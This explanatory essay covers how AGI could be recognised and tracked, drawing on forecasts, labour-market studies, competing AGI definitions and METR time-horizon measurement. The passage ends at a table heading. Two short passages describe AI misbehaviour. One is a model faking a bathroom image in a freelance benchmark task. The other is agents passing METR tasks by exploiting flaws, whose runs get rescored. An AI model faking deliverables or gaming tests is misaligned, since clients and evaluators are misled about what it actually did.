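People have suggested many feats as signs that AGI was close. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer, lists playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation), creating art and driving cars. AI has now done all of these, but none convinced most people that AGI was imminent.

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Eric Martínez's reanalysis, *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), put the model at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers. Either score would have astonished most people in 2017, but people argued about which one was right.

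Mathematics followed a similar course. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies' systems got full marks a year later. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) describes the dispute over credit that followed. That month, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026) that AI can solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. They were defending mathematics, not estimating when AGI would arrive,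 but their response resembles what happened in chess, where people reconsidered what the task was worth once a machine had done it.

AI researchers' forecasts changed during these years, but not in step with progress in AI. In surveys by Grace and colleagues, their median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was around 2060 in both 2016 and 2022, despite large advances in language models in between. In the 2023 survey, it was 2047. Part of the shift may reflect who answered, since the 2023 survey covered more conferences, but a 13-year shift in one year is striking after six years of almost no change.

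ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Researchers already had models nearly as good, so they learned fairly little from its release about what AI could do. But it spread so fast that its users all knew everyone else was talking about it too, which looks a lot like common knowledge. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and some of the field's most respected scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Grace had suggested in 2021 that a famous scientist's endorsement would work more like a fire alarm than a technical result would. By the end of 2023, Britain had founded its AI Security Institute, and worrying about AI in public was much less embarrassing than it had been in 2017.

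Yudkowsky therefore seems to have been too pessimistic about whether people would react before AGI, but right that they wouldn't agree on how near it was. He predicted that even in the last years before AGI, sceptics would point out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI now does both. This could mean that AGI is very close or that Yudkowsky misjudged which abilities would come last, and we can't tell which from these abilities alone.

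The only alarm the essay allowed for was an actual running AGI. Even that is now doubtful, because when Huang and Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI was here, people went on arguing about whether it was. Yudkowsky advised anyone who planned to work on the problem "later" to work out, every six months and without waiting for a signal, the best plan they could for making AGI safe with something like current technology, and to publish it even if they knew it wasn't good enough.

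## The case for tracking AI's use and effects instead of AGI

Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about whether anyone will get a clear warning of AGI, but both think AGI is what people need to be warned about. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, do not. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. They call AI "normal" even though they expect it to bring changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. They think those changes will come from how people use AI, and that governments should therefore monitor its use.

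### How capability turns into effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their essay, Narayanan pairs each stage with a kind of measurement and some causes of delay.

| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
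| Products | AI code editors | Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI | Products are less reliable than the models' scores suggest |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
| Adaptation | Software made for one person or team | Economic indicators | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

Most tests for AGI belong in the first row, while most of what governments care about happens in the last. That last stage is the slowest, which is why factories took decades to benefit from electricity. At first, owners swapped the steam engine for an electric generator and left the rest of the factory alone, which didn't work well. The gains came when they realised that electricity can go wherever a machine needs it and rearranged the floor around the assembly line. *What will be left for us to work on?*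 (2026), the published version of Narayanan's July keynote to a machine learning conference, says the equivalent change for AI has not really begun, even in software.

Adoption figures can make AI's use and effects look larger than they are. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Assuming that AI makes an hour of work about 25% more productive, the slides estimate that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points. These figures are from 2025 or earlier, so current use is probably higher.

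ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in two months, a popular example of how fast AI spreads. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of these users were curious people trying something new, and that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after it first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

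Software engineering is a good test of the argument because engineers adopted AI early and few regulations stop them from using it. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the job into three layers: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. AI mainly speeds up the writing, which Narayanan thinks was only about a third of the work.

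Suppose a project takes 30 days, with 10 for each layer. If AI makes writing code ten times faster, the project still takes 21 days, so engineers are only 1.4 times as productive. Even instant coding would leave 20 days of work. But if AI also halves the time for the other two layers, the project takes 11 days. The argument therefore depends on those layers staying slow, and Narayanan and Kapoor think better models alone won't speed them up. Their case is more convincing for working out what a customer wants than for testing and maintenance, some of which coding agents already do.

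### Why a declaration of AGI would settle little

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI is neither observable nor immediate in the way the Manhattan Project's bomb was. A bomb either explodes or doesn't, and its use helped end a war quickly. Nobody can apply a definition of AGI based on economic impact until the impact has happened, and a system could meet a definition based on test scores but still be of little use at work. Whether AI can outperform medical researchers, for instance, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients.

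They also distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do when given a task, from its power, which is what people allow it to do, such as ordering materials or directing staff without approval. If they are right, a regulator learns more from finding out where companies have removed human oversight than from a model's test scores. But this assumes that people can keep restricting a very capable system, which many people worried about AGI doubt.

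Test scores also provide little information about reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, which a firm could then safely hand over to it. Or it might fail 30% of the time on any task, so somebody would have to check all its work. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguished between these cases. The team measured reliability directly in models released over about two years and found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy had risen sharply.

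### AGI as a sales pitch

Other critics object to the way companies use the idea of AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research body critical of the AI industry, thinks the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for computing power and gives governments an excuse to ignore the effects of AI already in use. The promise can also override other goals. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway, reasoning that would make more data centres the best hope for the climate.

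Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, uses the term "generality debt" for postponing decisions because people expect a future general system to make them. Salvaggio points out that labour unions have had very little say in discussions of AGI, even though AGI's main purpose is to transform labour. When a company announces progress towards AGI, Salvaggio wants policymakers to ask exactly what the system does, because almost any result can pass for progress when nobody has defined the goal.

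Both critics cite a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is weak evidence now, because AI has since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

The argument about motives is better. NVIDIA earns more if people believe that AGI is here, so Huang's claim that it is here is weak evidence. That is a strong reason not to let companies decide when AGI has arrived. It is a much weaker reason for governments not to look for AGI, because the claim could still be true and the obvious remedy is for somebody without a stake to check it.

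### What AI can do with real work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that somebody paid for, mostly collected from freelancers on Upwork. They include product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

An AI agent gets the same instructions and files the freelancer had. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%.

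By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In its November launch post for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in about a year.

Some of the increase came from better test conditions. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised their drafts. These conditions are closer to how a firm would use the agents, but they also mean the early scores probably understated what the older models could do.

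The projects also suggest why a higher score might not change the market straight away. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount each time, each success would have cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), more than the average freelancer charged. At 41.3% and the same budget, the cost falls to about $360, below the average price but still above the median. A client would also have to pay someone to find the good results. That is hard to automate. The center's AI judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model.

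So the index is a capability test with unusually realistic tasks, and it doesn't measure whether anyone is replacing freelancers with AI. It leaves out projects that require talking to the client, for example. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole profession. Hong's tests are consistent with this view, since Fable 5.2 fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee in the same month it set the index's record.

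Uplift studies come closer to measuring AI's effects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks, which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer when allowed to use it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. People may therefore misjudge even whether AI is helping them, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys, the usual measure of adoption.

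*We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (2026) reports METR's second trial, run in late 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thinks the results understate the benefit, and it is redesigning the study. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it, so this kind of experiment may fail when the effects are largest.

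### Growth and jobs

The largest effect of AI on the American economy so far comes from building it. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that data centre construction has raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The spending is much larger, but most of it goes on imports, which don't count towards GDP. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". AI's measured effect on GDP therefore mostly reflects how much companies spend on it, and could fall if investors lose confidence, even while AI becomes more useful.

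Economists would also expect weak productivity figures early on, even from a very important technology. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains that a new technology requires firms to spend time on retraining and reorganisation, and that official statistics mostly don't count the results as output.

For example, a firm with 100 workers sells $10 million of goods a year. For two years, 10 of the workers stop making goods and redesign the firm's processes around AI. Sales fall to $9 million a year, so productivity seems to drop by 10%, even though the 10 workers are producing something valuable. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the new processes raise sales to $12 million. Productivity seems to jump, but the statistics exaggerate the gain because they leave out what the firm invested to get it. On a graph, the dip followed by the rise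 looks like a J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that correcting for this in computer hardware and software would put US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official level. The J-curve therefore helps Narayanan and Kapoor explain why AI's effects are hard to see, but it also makes those effects harder to use as a warning, because productivity would look poor at first whether AI was a disappointment or about to transform the economy.

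Employment figures may change sooner, but researchers disagree about what they show. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, of Stanford, found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

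The French and American results are fairly consistent with each other, because a firm can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone. If new recruits make up 5% of an occupation each year and firms hire a fifth fewer of them, total headcount is only 1% lower after a year. Entry-level hiring is therefore a better early indicator than unemployment. The Canadian result makes the cause less certain, since a weak economy would also hurt young people first. AI could still have caused the extra decline in exposed jobs, but it isn't possible to determine how much of it from studies of three countries that used different methods.

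Governments could collect better data cheaply. In March 2025, for example, New York became the first US state to add a checkbox about AI to the notices that employers file before large layoffs (Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Willison 2026). Employers' answers need checking, though. In every case Narayanan and Kapoor examined, the company that blamed AI for layoffs was under financial pressure and was using AI as a convenient excuse.

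### The danger of looking too late

Tracking only AI's effects is riskiest if AI companies automate their own research, because effects lag behind capability. A company could develop several generations of models internally while employment and productivity hardly changed. By the time the statistics changed, the systems responsible might be far more capable than any that regulators had prepared for.

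Narayanan replies that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory can suddenly put everyone out of work. New drugs, for example, would still need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years. "Recursive self-improvement", the usual term for AI that builds better AI, could mean that a model tries many small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work, similar to software that researchers have used for years. It could also mean, at the other extreme, that AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. Narayanan expects AI to improve fastest where a computer can check the result, such as a model's speed, and more slowly where success depends on judgement.

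This is a good reply about jobs, but it is less reassuring about deliberate harm. Electricity raised productivity only after manufacturers built a new kind of factory. But a criminal group with a model that can break into well-protected networks doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adapt, so the first effect a government could observe might be the attack itself.

Effect indicators also cover only the effects that people thought to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions and their harm to some users' mental health surprised most observers, while the widespread AI election manipulation that many people predicted did not happen. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, oliviahelens writes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that this is the wrong question. AI might change what it means to be human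 more than any earlier technology, and employment surveys would not measure that change.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of the objection about laboratories. They accept that recursive self-improvement is possible, that society needs early warning of it, and that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens. But they don't think AGI is a useful name for what to watch, because a system could meet a definition of AGI without being able to improve itself, or improve itself without meeting the definition. They are turning their leaderboard of AI agents into a system to detect when agents cross thresholds that matter in particular fields. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, includes one from August 2026 on two early case studies, titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". In practice, then, they favor tracking effects and a few specific capabilities, and ignoring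 announcements of AGI.

### What each side would expect next

Neither side has published a full list of predictions for the next few years, but their arguments imply different results.

| Observation | If AI is a normal technology | If rapid automation is close |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance work of the kinds AI can now complete | Clients still hire people, who use AI to do more | Clients soon pay for far fewer hours of human work |
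| Employment in exposed jobs | Tasks change, but most experienced workers keep their jobs | The gap spreads from young workers to experienced ones |
| A company automates most of its AI research | Models become faster and cheaper, with little sudden change elsewhere | Abilities jump in many fields within months, including those that need judgement |
| Official productivity figures | Small gains for years | Small gains at first |

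The last row won't help decide between the two views for some time. Rising benchmark scores won't either, because both sides expect them. The freelance market seems the most useful place to look, since the Remote Labor Index already shows which kinds of project AI can do and freelance websites have records of what clients are paying for. If scores keep rising and clients keep hiring people for the same projects at similar prices, slow diffusion will look much more plausible. If the work disappears within a year or two of AI becoming able to do it, the comparison with electricity will look weak, at least for work sold online.

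When supporters of short timelines asked Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 what the world would look like in 2027, the two answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". They didn't say how to measure this, so people may end up arguing about whether the prediction came true, much as they argue about whether AGI has arrived.

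## Whether AGI can be defined well enough to track

People disagree about whether AGI has arrived partly because they mean different things by it. When Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, he meant AI that rivals the human brain and can take a person's place in almost any industrial or military operation. Most later definitions leave out physical work. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes this change to robots' persistent trouble handling objects. Leaving out physical work made the test for AGI easier, contrary to the common complaint that people make it harder whenever a machine passes it.

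To be usable for monitoring, a definition of AGI must specify which tasks count, whom to compare the system with, how well it must perform, and how many tasks it may fail. The main proposed definitions differ on all four points.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). The last column below follows the paper's September 2025 revision.

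| Level | Performance required | General systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT and similar chatbots |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | None |

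A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It has to be able to do the tasks, but it doesn't have to be deployed. Its performance is compared with that of people who have the relevant skill, so testers would judge its English writing against that of literate, fluent adults. The writer Benjamin Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers fill most jobs with specialists, not with people picked at random.

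Two people who both say that AGI is five years away may be expecting very different machines, because definitions of AGI fall at different levels. Morris and colleagues assign level 1 to a 2023 claim that chatbots were already AGI, level 2 to many other definitions, and level 4 to OpenAI's definition.

However, the paper doesn't specify the tasks or the share of them that a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect that share to be very high but probably below 100%. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and a system reaches the Competent level on 170 of them, or 85%. It is a Competent AGI if the pass mark is 80% but not if it is 90%. If someone drops 20 of the failed tasks as unrepresentative, the same system scores 94% and passes either way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such revisions follow no fixed procedure and remain tied to Google DeepMind,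 which builds AI itself.

Another objection is that the paper treats generality as all or nothing. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead uses five grades of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these grades depend on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. Grades make gradual progress easier to see, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

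It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level than to show that it has, because testers only have to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

### Scores based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of intelligence tests. The paper scores ten abilities out of 10 points each, and a system must score all 100 points to count as AGI.

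| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Long-term storage includes tasks such as recalling a grocery list from earlier in the day, which neither model could do on its own. Developers compensate by keeping very long texts in the model's context window or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they fail on jobs that require weeks of accumulated context.

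This framework sets a clear but demanding standard. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 describes somebody who has mastered every area tested, so many people with degrees would presumably fall short. Two careful graders could also reach different totals, because the paper describes tasks and gives examples instead of providing a fixed set of questions. The lack of fixed questions does make it harder for companies to train their models on the answers.

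Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also lists ten abilities drawn from psychology, but it adds attention, social cognition and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and treats speed separately. Testers would give the same private tasks for each ability to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The result would be a profile showing what percentage of these adults the system beats on each ability, with no overall score.

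A system above the median on all ten abilities would probably do well in many settings, while one below the median on any of them would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. Few people meet this standard. If the ten abilities were independent, only about one person in a thousand would (0.5<sup>10</sup>), although the real figure is higher because people who are good at one tend to be good at others. The standard is easier in one way than the one in *Levels of AGI*, since a system could reason better than most adults and still be worse at accounting than most accountants.

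Nobody could apply the whole framework when it came out, because half of it lacked good tests. In March 2026 Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, social cognition and executive functions such as planning.

### How an average hides a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can be misleading. A system could score 90 while being unable to store new memories, which would severely limit what it could do. Equal weights add to the problem. Reynolds (2025) observes in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system scoring 90% on speed collects nine points even if it has no long-term memory.

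Average scores are less misleading in human intelligence testing because people who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. AI abilities are much less correlated, so two systems with the same average can have very different strengths and weaknesses.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of stricter averages. For scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, the formula is

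*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = [(*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) ÷ *n*]<sup>1/*p*</sup>

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak abilities count for more. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. Here are three imaginary systems, each with ten abilities scored out of 100:

| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
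|---|---|---|---|
| 91 on all ten abilities | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| 100 on nine, 10 on memory | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| 100 on nine, 1 on memory | 90 | 63 | 9 |

The ordinary average barely distinguishes a capable all-rounder from a brilliant amnesiac. The harmonic mean separates them by more than 80 points.

GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, and a single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1. By this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

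Strict averages such as the geometric mean have their own drawback for monitoring. Suppose GPT-5's memory score rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed. Its ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 60, and a government tracking that figure might miss the improvement. Its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54, and a government tracking that instead would have seen no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5, then a sudden jump. Publishing all ten scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, avoids both problems.

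### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This definition is closer to what governments worry about than a psychological test is, and evaluators can use existing prices to weight each task by importance. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. They also point out that law or custom might keep a system from doing work it is capable of.

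Prices also change when AI takes over the work. Suppose people do $100 billion of work a year, and AI takes over tasks that account for $60 billion of it. Competition between AI companies then cuts the price of those tasks by 90%, to $6 billion. If the amount of work stays the same, AI does 60% of it at the old prices but only 13% at the new ones (6 ÷ 46). If a definition of AGI used current prices, AI could seem to meet it and then fall short as prices dropped. A usable economic definition therefore has to use prices from a fixed year, much as statisticians do when they calculate real GDP.

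OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly defined AGI even more simply, as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check whether a system meets this definition, but Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has made billions without being intelligent.

### GPT-6 Astra under different rules

Greg Brockman said of Astra's release, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang said for the second time in 2026 that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he cited the popularity of AI agents the first time. Neither executive named a test in September, so the AGI Society compared Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed.

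One of them, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI system in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% in a set-up that preserves its reasoning between requests. Losing that reasoning presumably makes it much harder to discover the game's rules.

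The lower score is useful for comparing models from different companies on equal terms, and the higher one for showing what Astra can do with better support. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* favours testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose how the parts work. It also concedes that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. The choice matters a lot for monitoring progress, because ARC-AGI-3 is saturated in the set-up with the higher score but still has room for improvement in the other.

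Even the higher score doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize designed the benchmark to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize cautions that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Astra's other results are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem also doesn't show that Astra can make such discoveries itself, because a more capable internal model found the solution and Astra helped to formalise and verify it.

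Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, responded to Huang by pointing to a list of ten very different tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They had agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. This rule is easy to understand, and three failures are enough to show that a system doesn't meet it. But it allows any two failures, however serious, so a system could meet it without being AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

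*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, says that Astra meets the definition of "competent AGI" that the firm published 13 months earlier. That definition requires a system to be effective in a specific domain under close supervision. Google DeepMind uses the same term for a system that matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it doesn't classify a system that works in only one domain as general.

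| Rule | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Yes |
| Marcus and Brundage's list | Probably, if it can do any eight of the ten tasks |
| *Levels of AGI*, Competent level | Undecided until someone fixes the tasks and the pass mark |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | Undecided until there are good tests for all ten abilities |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Only if it scores 100; the project's website has scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but not for Astra |
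| OpenAI's charter | No, if the Remote Labor Index is a fair sample of work, since Astra matched freelancers on only about 21% of projects |

Better data on Astra would fill some gaps in this table, but the answers would still differ. Brockman's claim looks weak by OpenAI's own published definition. The Remote Labor Index covers only some kinds of freelance work, so it can't rule the claim out. But someone who thinks Astra outperforms people at most paid work should be able to show it on a broader sample.

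### The American renaming of AI

Three weeks later, on 29 September 2026, President Trump made the vocabulary more confusing by ordering federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. A document about the change bore the signatures of the president and six technology leaders, including Huang and Brockman, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

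Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'* that researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, which no public system does. A US order applies the name "super intelligence" to whatever US law already defines as AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so software that suggests films could count as super intelligence.

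The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a proper definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. As of early December, he does not appear to have published a definition, though Congress may have received a draft privately. Unless the final version is much narrower, it will not help anyone decide whether a system is AGI. Meanwhile, searches of new federal documents for signs of official concern about superintelligence will turn up routine paperwork about ordinary software.

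### Tracking without a threshold

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI's abilities are so uneven that there is "no clear finish line" at which it becomes AGI. A system might threaten national security and still not qualify because it can't fold clothes. Instead of an AGI threshold, the paper proposes basing policy on three dangerous capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology, and fully autonomous AI research. Astra supports this argument, since OpenAI had already judged its hacking abilities "Critical" while people were still arguing about what to call it.

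Hendrycks proposed a 100-point definition of AGI seven months after that paper, but the two positions are compatible. *A Definition of AGI* also says that AI capable of causing a pandemic or conducting its own research could arrive before or after AGI.

Uneven abilities are a good reason not to make policy depend on the word "AGI", but a much weaker reason not to measure general abilities, which can be measured without deciding when a system becomes AGI. Google DeepMind's profiles can show a system improving at memory or planning, and time horizons and composite indices can show progress more crudely. Tracking only a short list of dangerous capabilities would miss some important changes. For example, an AI system that learned to remember its work from week to week might become useful in hundreds of occupations without getting any better at virology.

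Without a threshold, though, a company can advertise only its best three scores out of ten. Laws, contracts and forecasts also need a definite answer at some point, since nobody can say whether a forecast of "AGI by 2030" was right without a rule for deciding. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no single regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI. Legislators can avoid this problem by writing the particular ability and pass mark they care about into each law, because a rule on hacking tools and a rule on unemployment insurance don't need the same threshold.

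AGI can be defined well enough to track progress towards it, but not yet well enough for an announcement of its arrival to mean much. Above all, monitors need the definitions to show which abilities have changed. If GPT-5's speed score rose from 30% to 60%, its total would rise from 57 to 60. The total would also be 60 if its memory score rose from 0% to 30% instead, but that change would matter far more.

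## What capability measures show and where they fail

Most of the public argument about how fast AI is improving concerns three graphs. METR's shows the length of task that AI systems can complete, and Epoch AI's combines many benchmarks into a single score. OpenAI published the newest in November 2026, and it shows how well the company's models predict text. OpenAI's graph shows a sharp acceleration in 2026 and the other two show nothing comparable, so it matters what each one measures.

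### How METR measures a time horizon

It is hard to know what a benchmark score of 70% means for real work. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed using human working time as the unit instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. The suite it adopted in January 2026 has 228 of them.
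2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take two, four and eight hours, METR counts it as a four-hour task.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it passed by exploiting a flaw in the task, and rescore them.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
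5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

If *h* is the horizon and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>]

For an imaginary agent with a four-hour horizon and a *k* of 1, the formula gives these chances:

| Length of task for a person | Agent's chance of success |
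|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 64 hours | 6% |

The same curve gives an 80% time horizon, which is one hour for this agent. METR publishes both figures.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an agent can do, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their reliability also varies among tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a firm could safely hand over some two-hour tasks if it could identify the ones the model reliably completes.

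### How fast the horizon has grown

The rate of growth depends heavily on where one starts counting. These estimates are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, and the last column converts them to yearly growth:

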